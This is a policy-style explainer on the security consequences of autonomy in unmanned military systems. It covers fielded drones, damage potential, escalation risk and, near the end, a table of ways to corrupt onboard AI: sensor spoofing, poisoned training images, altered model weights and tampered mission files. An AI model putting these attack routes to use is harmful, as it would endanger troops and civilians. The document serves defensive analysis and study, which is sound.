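# Security consequences of onboard autonomy in unmanned military systems

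## What does onboard autonomy do in an unmanned military system?

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no crew aboard, together with its control station, communication links and software. Armed forces use unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles to scout, carry supplies, jam radios and attack. In the simplest arrangement, a remote operator steers the vehicle by radio and makes every decision. Onboard autonomy is the ability of the vehicle's own computers to make and carry out some of those decisions without an operator's input at that moment. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dated automated target recognition to the 1970s. It found that the weapons then able to select and attack targets by themselves were mostly defensive, built for situations in which a crew could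 not react in time. The war in Ukraine has since brought similar functions to cheap attack drones.

Onboard autonomy affects security because an adversary may get into the computer that makes the decisions. An intrusion is any unauthorised access to, or influence over, a system's software, data, links or sensor inputs. The harm depends on which part the intruder reaches and what that part controls.

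### The parts of the system

A patrol boat and an attack drone have little in common mechanically, but their control systems follow much the same layout:

- The control station holds the operator's screens and controls and the software for planning a mission. It may fill a shipping container or fit on a tablet.
- The data link carries commands out and brings video and status reports back, by radio, satellite, mobile network or fibre-optic cable.
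- The flight controller (on a ground vehicle, the drive controller) is a small computer that keeps the vehicle stable and turns an instruction such as "go to this point" into movements of motors and rudders.
- The mission computer sits above the flight controller and works out where to go and what to do there. A basic remote-controlled drone has none.
- The sensors include cameras, a satellite navigation receiver, an altimeter and instruments that measure acceleration and rotation.
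- The AI model is software, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, that runs on the mission computer and turns camera pictures into labels, positions and confidence scores.
- The payload is whatever the vehicle carries to do its job, such as a better camera, a jammer or a warhead.

### One mission, flown two ways

Suppose an army sends a small armed aircraft to find and hit a radar vehicle a few kilometres behind the front. A remote pilot launches it and steers using video sent over a radio link. The flight controller keeps the aircraft level. A satellite receiver supplies its position, and the pilot notices if that disagrees with the video. The pilot spots what looks like a radar vehicle, checks it against the orders, decides that it is the right one and flies the aircraft into it. The pilot makes all of these judgements at the control station. If the link fails partway through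 the flight, the aircraft can only fall back on its lost-link behaviour, a preset response such as circling or flying home.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish start-up Scaleout, describes a test in which an aircraft used onboard software to select and pursue a target, with no operator involved in the pursuit. An AI model labelled objects in the camera picture. Other software estimated each object's position on the ground, scored the objects against criteria set for the mission and passed the highest-scoring one to navigation. When the target dropped out of sight, the aircraft flew to the target's last known position and looked again. Once it had found the target, it steered towards it continuously. The ranking kept updating in flight, so a higher-scoring vehicle that came into view could replace the first target without anyone's approval.

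In this second mission, people make most of the judgements before the flight. They draw the search area, choose the target types, set the scoring criteria and train the model, and the aircraft carries the results as files. The data link now only carries reports. Scaleout's aircraft sent its detections to the ground and to other drones when a radio link was available, and stored them when it was not.

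### Which functions can move on board

Designers delegate functions to an unmanned system one at a time, so "autonomous" is a poor description of a whole vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted these functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and the health management of the system. For security analysis, it helps to divide targeting further into recognising an object, choosing to attack it and carrying out the attack, because an intruder could disturb each step separately.

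Navigation is the least disputed function of onboard autonomy. The Russian V2U attack drone flies low without satellite navigation by combining a laser altimeter with stored terrain profiles, according to Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Drones often have onboard object recognition without the authority to attack. ZALA Aero, a Russian manufacturer, sells software for its civilian drones that scans live video on board, marks features such as a hot pipeline or the edge of a flood, and sends their positions to the ground. In the company's military chain, as Bondar reconstructs it, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets in flight, the ground station selects one, and a separate attack drone receives the coordinates.

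An operator can delegate engagement to a drone without delegating target recognition. The Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300, has a simple homing system. The operator locks it onto something in the camera picture, and onboard vision software then follows that patch of contrast and movement to impact, even if the link fails on the way. The software does not classify the target as, for example, a tank or a truck.

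Target selection, the choice of which object to attack, comes between recognition and engagement. Scaleout's ranking software is a clear example of onboard target selection.

Coordination means that vehicles divide the work among themselves. According to The Decoder, a person using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer marks an area and authorises an attack, and the drones then decide which of them strikes and when. If one fails, the others take over its task. V2U drones may coordinate without radio by recognising markings painted on one another's wings, though Bondar notes that this is an inference from footage.

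Self-diagnosis means detecting faults and responding to them. In a demonstration by Lockheed Martin (2025), AI responded to simulated fuel problems by producing new routes within seconds, and the operator chose among them. The software ran in the ground control system, so the test showed automated planning for an unmanned aircraft rather than onboard autonomy in the strict sense.

### In, on and out of the loop

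With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action, such as an attack, until a person approves it. Airbus (2026) describes its own design this way. The software flies the aircraft and proposes actions, and the operator gives the final authorisation for critical decisions. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

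American policy draws its lines elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, contains three definitions that much of the international debate borrows:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and steer itself in, so long as the operator keeps the decision about which targets to engage.
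- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous can depend on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model within a certain area has therefore not selected a target, and the drone is an autonomous weapon. It would still be one if a supervisor could stop it, because supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons.

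These definitions classify a weapon by who selects its target, not by whether anyone can call it back. The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. By the same reasoning, a Molniya that has lost its link after lock-on is also semi-autonomous, although no one can stop it. This leaves a gap in dealing with intrusion, because the ability to stop a misbehaving weapon matters whoever chose its target. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so it does not cover a reconnaissance drone whose labels a human operator uses to decide where to shoot. For the systems it does cover, its approach to security is broad, since the Department's definition of a "failure" includes enemy cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals that it accepts as true).

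### What an intrusion can harm

Security engineers usually sort the harm from an intrusion under secrecy, correctness and availability, or in their own vocabulary confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Secrecy fails when an adversary learns the information stored in the system. Ukrainian investigators gave an example in August 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, they recovered the computer from a Russian attack drone, found that its makers had not encrypted it, and could view the terrain images it used to navigate. They also examined its code, which they said showed the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. A plain radio-controlled drone would have revealed far less, because the pilot would have held that knowledge.

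Correctness fails when the system works from false or altered information, such as a counterfeit satellite position, a changed map, or a model that has learnt the wrong label. The vehicle may keep running smoothly, which makes the failure hard to notice. Availability fails when the system, or a part it needs, stops working when needed. A jammed radio link is the typical case, and it explains much of the recent interest in autonomy.

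### Why militaries move decisions on board

Jammers block a radio link with noise, which is often enough to defeat a remotely piloted drone because the pilot loses the picture and the controls together. Designers have responded by making drones less dependent on the link. Bondar reports that V2U drones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, which left no control signal to jam. A fibre-optic cable unspooling behind the drone also defeats jamming, but it adds weight and reduces range and payload, whereas the Molniya's homing system reduces neither.

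Jamming is the main reason for onboard autonomy, but Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded that military planners also hoped for speed, reach, better coordination and savings in manpower. Airbus says its software relieves tired pilots, who become mission managers. At Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026, three drones under a single operator hit three targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), which relies on Auterion's press release. The operator assigned objectives and authorised effects, but could hardly have flown all three drones by hand.

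How much a vehicle can do on its own depends on what sort of AI fits on it. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a trade-off between small and large models. A small, narrow model runs on a cheap onboard chip and responds quickly, but it cannot handle many complicated battlefield decisions. A large general-purpose model can take context into account, but it needs more memory and power than a small drone can carry. It is also too slow for many flying tasks and has not yet been shown to perform reliably when conditions vary. An army can run the large model in a data centre and connect the drone to it over a link, but an enemy can jam or exploit that link too.

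GovAI expects militaries to mix the approaches, with the most sophisticated autonomy arriving first through remote computing and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft. It estimates that a model as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least another one to three years, if present trends in hardware and model efficiency hold. The estimate covers only what a drone could physically carry, and the model would also have to run quickly and reliably in flight.

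The paper also says that AI companies may refuse to let their best models run in combat zones for fear that someone will steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy can recover whatever is stored on it, including any weights.

### Where fielding stands in late 2026

Reports of "autonomous drones" mix staged demonstrations, deliveries of equipment and attacks in war. They are evidence of very different things.

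The fullest public demonstration of target selection comes from Sweden. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a low-cost drone running Scaleout's software searched an area at BAE Systems Bofors' Winter Demo 2026, detected and located several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, and the drone needed no communication. Tom's Hardware treats the arctic test that Scaleout described in February as a separate event. People had set the limits in advance, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stressed that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. Under the American definitions, this looks like an operator-supervised autonomous weapon,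 provided that the pilot could have intervened. The test took place on a prepared range with a handful of vehicles, and neither a NATO order nor combat use had followed when Tom's Hardware reported it.

The most widely delivered function is more modest. In July 2026 the Ukrainian maker Skyfall and the Swiss-US company Auterion began delivering a German-funded order of 50,000 Shrike drones to Ukraine, each fitted with Skynode S, a module that combines a computer and software. The operator designates a target through the onboard camera, and the drone locks on and flies itself there, even without radio or satellite navigation (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). A person still selects every target, so the Shrike is semi-autonomous under the American definition. The order is still being delivered, and its size does not show how often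 the module works under fire.

Lock-on guidance of this sort is already common in combat. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions, according to Bondar, and about 2,200 Molniya-2s were reportedly launched in September 2025 alone. Cases of a weapon selecting its own target are much rarer and harder to prove.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports a claim that about two years earlier ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. The claim rests largely on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer to whom a later Small Wars Journal article (2026) attributes it. That article notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

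The physical evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza reports that investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of this and similar Molniya drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six drones had flown together, and none transmitted a radio signal. The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it selected its final target, probably a propane tank, by itself. The target-selection software apparently worked, but the drone did not reach the target. The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building.

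The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. Investigators have to infer what the computer chose, and why, from its code and from where the drone was heading. Whether to call the weapon semi-autonomous is also open to argument. A person had picked that particular petrol station, so one could call its tanks a specific target group and the weapon semi-autonomous, but the operator never saw the tank or the people standing near it. Nobody could have called the drone off under either reading. The airframe was a Molniya, from the same family whose mass-produced versions only follow an operator's choice. This drone differed in its internal parts and software, and the two might look identical from the ground.

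Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar had already written in April that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U, and kept using it despite civilian casualties. In one of her cases, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they detected a gathering of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. But the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so human involvement in that attack is hard to rule out.

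Bondar nonetheless told a webinar, according to Defense Daily, that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention remains short of its promise. This is consistent with her April report, which credits Russia with "functional independence at the tactical edge", meaning a few narrow functions that work without a link, and explicitly not with comprehensive autonomy. The report also shows that claims often exceed actual capability. For example, the company Kronshtadt has advertised drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that it had ever fielded one. Similarly, Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* concludes that American drone autonomy is improving but "still requires significant pilot involvement", and GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

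## How does onboard autonomy change the damage an intruder can do?

Suppose an adversary tampers with the target-recognition software on the small armed aircraft from the earlier example, the one hunting a radar vehicle behind the front. The altered software labels a common type of friendly truck as the enemy radar.

If a remote pilot flies the aircraft, the false label appears as a box around the truck in the video. The pilot may recognise the truck and ignore the box, or may trust the box and attack. After a mistaken attack, somebody will probably report the mistake, and pilots can stop relying on the software. If the aircraft flies itself, the label passes straight to the software that ranks targets and then to navigation. The aircraft attacks the truck and, if it has ammunition left, looks for another truck.

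Jamming the radio link would probably end a remotely piloted aircraft's mission, and an intruder who could forge the pilot's commands could fly the aircraft somewhere else. Neither attack does much to an aircraft that needs no link. Onboard autonomy therefore prevents some attacks, but an intruder who corrupts the software gains control over decisions that a person used to check.

Cutting the communications link to keep hackers out removes one path for an intruder, but malicious software can still arrive when a technician connects the vehicle for maintenance. The operators also lose any chance of retaking control after launch. Paul Scharre called cutting the link "a strange choice" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He judged that it might make an intrusion somewhat less likely but would make the possible consequences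 far more severe.

That argument is strongest for an expensive aircraft whose link would probably survive jamming. Scharre expected capable militaries to keep short-range, jam-resistant links to a person in a nearby vehicle. The argument is weaker for a cheap attack drone at the Ukrainian front, where jamming may cut the link anyway, so the designer loses less by omitting it.

### Damage potential

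Scharre defined the risk of an autonomous system as the probability and the consequences of its doing something its operator did not intend. The cause could be a software bug, an odd interaction with the environment or a hacker. The consequences depend on what he called damage potential, which is the amount of harm the system could do before a person could correct it. For a weapon, this depends on several things:

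- the hazard of the task itself, including the size of the warhead and the kind of target
- the time between the start of the failure and the correction
- how quickly the weapon can attack one target after another
- how much ammunition it carries
- how far it can travel

Scharre compared four weapons that might all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. The two that exist are the HARM, a missile that an aircraft crew launches at a known or likely radar, and the Harpy, a single-use drone that circles over a wide area until it finds one. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones that carry missiles.

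| Weapon | Who chooses the specific target? | Where and when it can go wrong | Wrong targets before people can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The operator, before launch | A narrow area, for about four and a half minutes | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote operator, who approves each attack | A wide search area, but a narrow one for each missile | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | A wide area, for more than two and a half hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
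| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Possibly thousands of miles, for 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The same fault in the shared software would do much more damage in some of these four weapons than in others. The Harpy can be more dangerous than the HARM even if its warhead is no bigger, because it has more time and space in which to find something it should not hit. Scharre also told militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use at once, since a flaw in one is probably in all of them. By contrast, thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

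This account applies to intrusions as well as accidents, except that an intruder may be able to choose when the failure happens, for example by waiting until the whole fleet is in the air or friendly troops are within reach. A test showing that software misidentifies one target in 10,000 also gives little assurance if an adversary can find such a target and arrange for the weapon to encounter it.

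### An illustrative formula

Scharre gave no equation. One can combine most of his ingredients in a simple formula, which is an illustration and not a way of forecasting losses:

harmful actions = the smaller of (munitions available) and N × r × (time to notice + time to stop)

Here N is the number of vehicles affected, r is the number of harmful actions each vehicle takes per minute, and both times are in minutes. The munitions set an upper limit because a weapon without ammunition cannot attack. The table below uses r = 0.1, or one harmful action per vehicle every ten minutes, and gives each vehicle one munition.

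| Case | N | Minutes until stopped | N × r × time | Munitions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piloted vehicle | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Twenty piloted vehicles | 20 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| One autonomous vehicle | 1 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty autonomous vehicles | 20 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

A result of 0.2 means about one harmful action in every five such intrusions. Going from one piloted vehicle to twenty autonomous ones raises the result a hundredfold, but only part of that increase is due to autonomy. Twenty piloted vehicles that shared a flaw would also do twenty times the damage of one. The remaining fivefold increase comes from autonomy, because it takes longer for anyone to step in.

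Twenty vehicles acting at this rate use up their twenty munitions in ten minutes, so a supervisor who needs half an hour to stop them would intervene too late to prevent any of the harmful actions. If each vehicle carried four missiles, the upper limit on harmful actions would rise to 80, and the swarm would take all 60 before anyone stopped it.

In practice, the munitions are the only quantity the owner knows with any confidence. N depends on how many vehicles received the corrupted software or signal, which may not be clear until after an investigation. The value of r depends on how many objects within reach the corrupted software would accept as targets, and would vary from place to place. The 0.1 here is invented. The time to stop may be short when a link works, but without one a vehicle may continue until it runs out of fuel or ammunition.

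The formula also counts every harmful action equally, whether the vehicle hits an empty truck or a field hospital. It leaves out the probability that an intruder gets in at all, which is lower for a vehicle without a link.

### How long can a corrupted weapon go unnoticed?

Time to notice is probably the hardest input to estimate. It is a central concern of Kerstin Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Vignard wrote it because governments were discussing autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate UN meetings, with almost no overlap between the experts.

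Vignard expected advances in autonomous weapons and in hacking to drive each other. Hacking is an attractive way to counter an autonomous weapon because malicious code can sit in the weapon until the attacker needs it. Weapon makers would respond by strengthening their software, and attackers by developing better intrusions. Vignard thought this competition could be destabilising because states had no shared understanding of what restraint in either field should look like.

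Vignard worried more specifically about weapons that operate out of contact. If a weapon cannot communicate, its operators have no obvious way of knowing whether it is still working properly. A longer deployment also gives an adversary more time to find and use a flaw. Even if the owners discover the flaw first, they may be unable to repair the software remotely, recall the weapon or shut it down. Vignard pointed to the Heartbleed bug, which went undiscovered in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years, and to an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before somebody finds and fixes them.

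Those figures come from ordinary computers, and a drone that flies for twenty minutes is not exposed in the same way during its flight. But the files it carries may be months old. For underwater vehicles, the concern also applies during the mission. The Atlantic Council's 2026 wargame Aquatic Tiger featured AI-controlled submarine drones that had to stay submerged and avoid detection, so they relied heavily on plans made before departure. Their capabilities were assumed, and the systems are still in development, but real underwater vehicles also face limits on communication.

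Keeping the weapon in contact only partly solves the problem. Machine-learning systems sometimes find good solutions that no person would have thought of. Vignard's example was a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts called the move "non-human". Once operators get used to surprising behaviour, they can no longer rely on it as a warning that something is wrong.

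Vignard's paper analyzes what could happen. It documents no intrusion into an autonomous weapon, and much of its argument is based on other kinds of software. The reasoning about delay still holds up well without such a case, because it assumes only that the software has flaws and that nobody is watching.

### Tight coupling

A fault does more damage in a system where nothing between one step and the next can stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such systems tightly coupled. He argued that if they are also complex, serious accidents in them are "normal", meaning rare at any given moment but inevitable over a long enough period. Scharre's main illustration is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal set off a series of faults and automatic responses within 13 seconds. The operators, who were present throughout and had about 2,000 alarms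 to consult, took eight minutes to discover that one crucial valve was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

In an autonomous weapon, recognition, target selection and attack can follow one another without a pause for a person to intervene. Requiring a person to approve each attack adds that pause. Scharre compared that person to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. The operator may not prevent the first bad attack, but has a chance to react before the next.

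His best military evidence comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 24 March an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had misclassified the jet as a missile, and the system that should have identified it as friendly had failed. The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. After that, crews kept their batteries on standby. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and an operator brought a battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that it would then fire automatically. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These were two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the invasion.

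People may be poor safeguards against a first mistaken attack, but they can stop a weapon from repeating it. The operator who approved the attack on the Tornado did what an intruder who had corrupted the labels would have wanted, and the pilot in the truck example might do the same. Scharre pointed out that in both cases people quickly saw that something had gone wrong and stopped the weapon. A fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado mistake whenever the same conditions came up.

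Both readings seem right, and they are compatible. A person who approves each attack may well miss the first error but is much more likely to catch the tenth. In the formula, that person does more to shorten the delay than to prevent the fault.

### What the intruder wants

Intruders have different aims, and autonomy does not help or hinder all of them equally.

Autonomy makes a vehicle harder to disable in flight, since jamming the control link no longer works, but an intruder can try to disable it on the ground instead. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), another CNAS report, describes how a US Navy team testing the maintenance software for the F-35 fighter broke into it undetected. Schneider warned that without manual records as a backup, an attack on such software could ground a whole fleet. The F-35 has a pilot, but an autonomous fleet would depend on its support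 software at least as much. Subverting a single weapon might also be enough to ground a fleet. Vignard suggested that if one subverted weapon did serious damage, its owners might ground every weapon of that class while they investigated.

Autonomy can make a vehicle harder or easier to mislead, depending on which information is false. A drone that navigates by terrain, as the Russian V2U does, doesn't use satellite signals, so counterfeit ones cannot mislead it. But if false information reaches its cameras or maps, nobody is comparing the result with what they expected to see. Zachary Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that this may favour defenders, who have more control over the surroundings in which an attacker's machines must operate. He cites stickers on a stop sign that fooled a self-driving car, but hopes that a military system would be harder to trick because it would use several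 sensors.

Most of these writers worry chiefly about an intruder redirecting a weapon against its owners or civilians. Scharre pointed out that soldiers ordered to attack friendly forces could dismiss the order as a clumsy trick, and could recognise the coordinates of their own base. An autonomous weapon does neither unless someone has programmed it to check. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* (2026), imagine a state secretly altering the targeting software of a rival's swarm so that it attacks civilian infrastructure. This case is hypothetical and would be difficult to carry out precisely, because autonomy makes it easier to set off an attack than to control what is hit. An intruder who takes over a piloted aircraft's controls and video can look for a target and steer towards it, but one who alters software before a mission has to predict what the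 vehicle will encounter and may have no way to correct a wrong guess.

Autonomy involves a similar trade-off for information theft. An eavesdropper cannot intercept video from a drone that sends none, but the drone's wreckage can reveal more, as did the unencrypted computer that Ukrainian investigators recovered. Encryption would reduce the loss.

Autonomy may be most useful to an intruder who wants to provoke a conflict. Doing so requires little precision and perhaps only one attack, and the victim may never find out who was responsible.

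### Does greater capability bring greater vulnerability?

In her report, Schneider argues more broadly that intrusions are dangerous because an army comes to depend on the digital technology that makes it more effective, which makes that technology a valuable target for an enemy. She calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox.

Her main example is a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. The old analogue version is hard to read and needs a highly trained crew. A digital upgrade can receive targets from elsewhere, resist jamming and track more aircraft at once. For the Soviet-designed SA-3 missile system, the advertised chance of destroying a target is 0.5 with the analogue version and between 0.72 and 0.99 with a digital one. But the upgrade also brings networks, software and outsourced hardware that an enemy can attack. And because the crew no longer needs to understand how the radar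 works, they may lose the skills to notice tampering and take over by hand. Onboard autonomy could have the same effect on drone pilots.

Schneider argued that this combination gives both sides a reason to attack first in a crisis. The weaker side may see crippling its opponent's networks as its only chance. The stronger side knows this, and may attack to protect systems it cannot fight without. Schneider later generalised the argument, saying that instability grows with how much a military depends on a capability and how easily an adversary can exploit it, and that centralisation and dependence on data increase this instability. An article in War on the Rocks applied the paradox to poisoned data and to attacks on the algorithms that analyse data.

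Onboard autonomy can reduce dependence on networks. Vignard noted that some people cite vulnerability to jamming as an argument for autonomous weapons, since an arsenal that works without links is more resilient. In her 2016 scheme, Schneider described combining high capability with low vulnerability as impossible with the technology of the time. A drone that navigates and attacks without any link is at least a partial exception, though it is still vulnerable through its software and hardware, which she also counted as sources of vulnerability.

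Another reply is that Schneider's most worrying examples are hubs, such as the centres where the US Air Force processes intelligence from many aircraft. Thousands of cheap drones in separate units do not offer an enemy the same single target, although they may if they all receive their software from one place.

The incentive to strike first that Schneider describes also depends on circumstances. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) bears on her claim, though it does not reply to her by name. It treats the useful question as how cyber capabilities cause escalation under particular political conditions, rather than whether they do. Its four mechanisms include "Spark" and "Pressure Release", so the same kind of operation might start a conflict in one setting and help contain one in another.

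Schneider accepted that the trade-off was probably not unique to digital technology. Oil-fuelled navies were more powerful than their predecessors but depended on oil, which was one reason Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. She recommended keeping manual alternatives, training people to use them, and avoiding campaigns that fail without digital systems, though she admitted that this would cost money and sacrifice some effectiveness. For drones, the replies narrow the paradox but do not remove it, because the danger comes more from having no other way to fight when autonomy fails than from autonomy itself.

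### Misattribution and escalation

If an armed autonomous boat fired on a rival navy's ship during a tense stand-off, its owner might say that it had been hacked. The rival would have little reason to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing. Scharre describes a similar problem from 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Soviet officers could have called Washington on the hotline, but a government that had launched the missiles would also have denied it. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that an attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction.

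If a person had been steering the boat, investigators could question them and examine their commands. With an autonomous boat, investigators have to work out why it fired from its software and logs, and an intruder may have altered both. Vignard expected such an inquiry to have to choose between malfunction, human error and hostile attack. The inquiry could easily outlast the crisis. The confusion also helps a government that did order the attack, because it can more believably claim that it was hacked.

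*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can escalate without meaning to. Escalation is accidental when the state did not intend the act, for example because it lost control of a weapon. It is inadvertent when the state intended the act but did not know the other side would see it as an escalation. The hacked boat would be a case of accidental escalation by its owner. If the rival retaliates because it wrongly believes the attack was deliberate, the retaliation is intentional but based on a mistake the intruder caused. In a Texas National Security Review interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Schneider discusses accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation as three routes from cyber operations to nuclear instability.

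Autonomy may also affect how quickly an incident grows. Scharre noted that sending an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis could amount to letting the drone decide whether to start fighting. If both sides have such systems, they may respond to each other faster than people can follow. Vignard called the result a "flash conflict", after sudden stock market crashes, and observed that an intruder might set one off on purpose. One of her examples of such interactions is a biology textbook whose price rose above $23 million because two online sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. Regulators can stop trading on a stock exchange, but as Scharre pointed out, nobody can impose a similar pause in a war.

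Rules that help crews avoid misunderstandings may not help much here. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart of CNAS concluded after a wargame on unmanned systems that existing agreements between navies and air forces were inadequate. Some require precautions such as a permanent lookout, which an uncrewed vessel cannot provide, and others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft.

Past accidents give some reason for calm. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. In those incidents, though, people usually had time to find out what had happened. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that an intruder could hack an unmanned vehicle carrying nuclear weapons, but expect cautious governments to be slow to trust machine learning with nuclear operations. They add that good automation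 could give leaders more time to decide.

### What the wargames can show

No real crisis has tested these arguments, so researchers have tested them in wargames. The best known is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players fought a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show the other side how committed they were.

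This use of the settings matters for intrusion, although RAND did not make that connection. If leaders show resolve by giving their machines more freedom, they remove human checks just when a corrupted machine could do the most political harm. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

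The game is weak evidence for how often any of this would happen. RAND called the work exploratory, drew its lessons from a single wargame and recommended playing more scenarios. One game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not that the players would have avoided escalation with crewed forces, because nobody replayed the crisis with them. The published takeaways cover speed, signalling and accidents, but not hacked weapons.

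Later researchers have tried to make such comparisons. CSIS ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This design can separate the effect of that knowledge from the habits of a particular group of players, which RAND's could not. League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a crisis game between two nuclear-armed states, and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows yet. Their game concerns AI that advises or replaces leaders, not AI on board a drone.

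To test misattribution directly, researchers could give every group of players the same incident, such as the boat firing on the ship. They would tell some groups that the boat had a remote pilot and others that it was autonomous, and all groups would hear its owner blame a hacker. The researchers could then compare how many groups in each condition retaliated before knowing who was responsible.

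## How can an intruder corrupt decisions made on board?

An adversary can deceive a system by presenting false inputs to its sensors, even when the system is working as designed. This needs no break-in, and the effect usually ends when the false inputs do. An adversary can also alter the system itself, including its AI model, mission files or software. That requires access at some point, perhaps months before the flight, but the change may survive many missions and have no visible effect until a particular condition triggers it.

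In the small armed aircraft from the earlier example, information passes from the sensors to the AI model, then to the ranking software and finally to the flight controller. If each step accepts the previous result without checking it, a false value early in the chain can reach the steering without further interference by the intruder.

| What the adversary corrupts | Example | Access needed | How long it lasts |
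|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | A counterfeit satellite signal, or a printed pattern on a vehicle | None | Usually as long as the false input |
| AI model | Mislabelled training images, or altered weights | Training data or model files | Until the owner replaces the model |
| Mission data | A moved search area or a changed target list | The planning computer, or the files on their way to the vehicle | Until someone loads correct files |
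| Onboard software | An altered ranking program | The vehicle or its updates | Until someone reinstalls clean software |
| Supplier or maintenance computer | Any of the changes to models, files or software | The company's or workshop's network | Possibly through several reinstallations |

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has a programme called SABER on these attacks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, by the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with a battlefield AI system or extract information from it. Several are in databases and model-building tools far from any vehicle.

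One of Bastian's eight points is that an adversary could change a system by deceiving it, without breaking in. The adversary could arrange what an army's sensors see, knowing that the army may later train a model on the recordings. The next version of the model would then learn something false.

### False satellite signals

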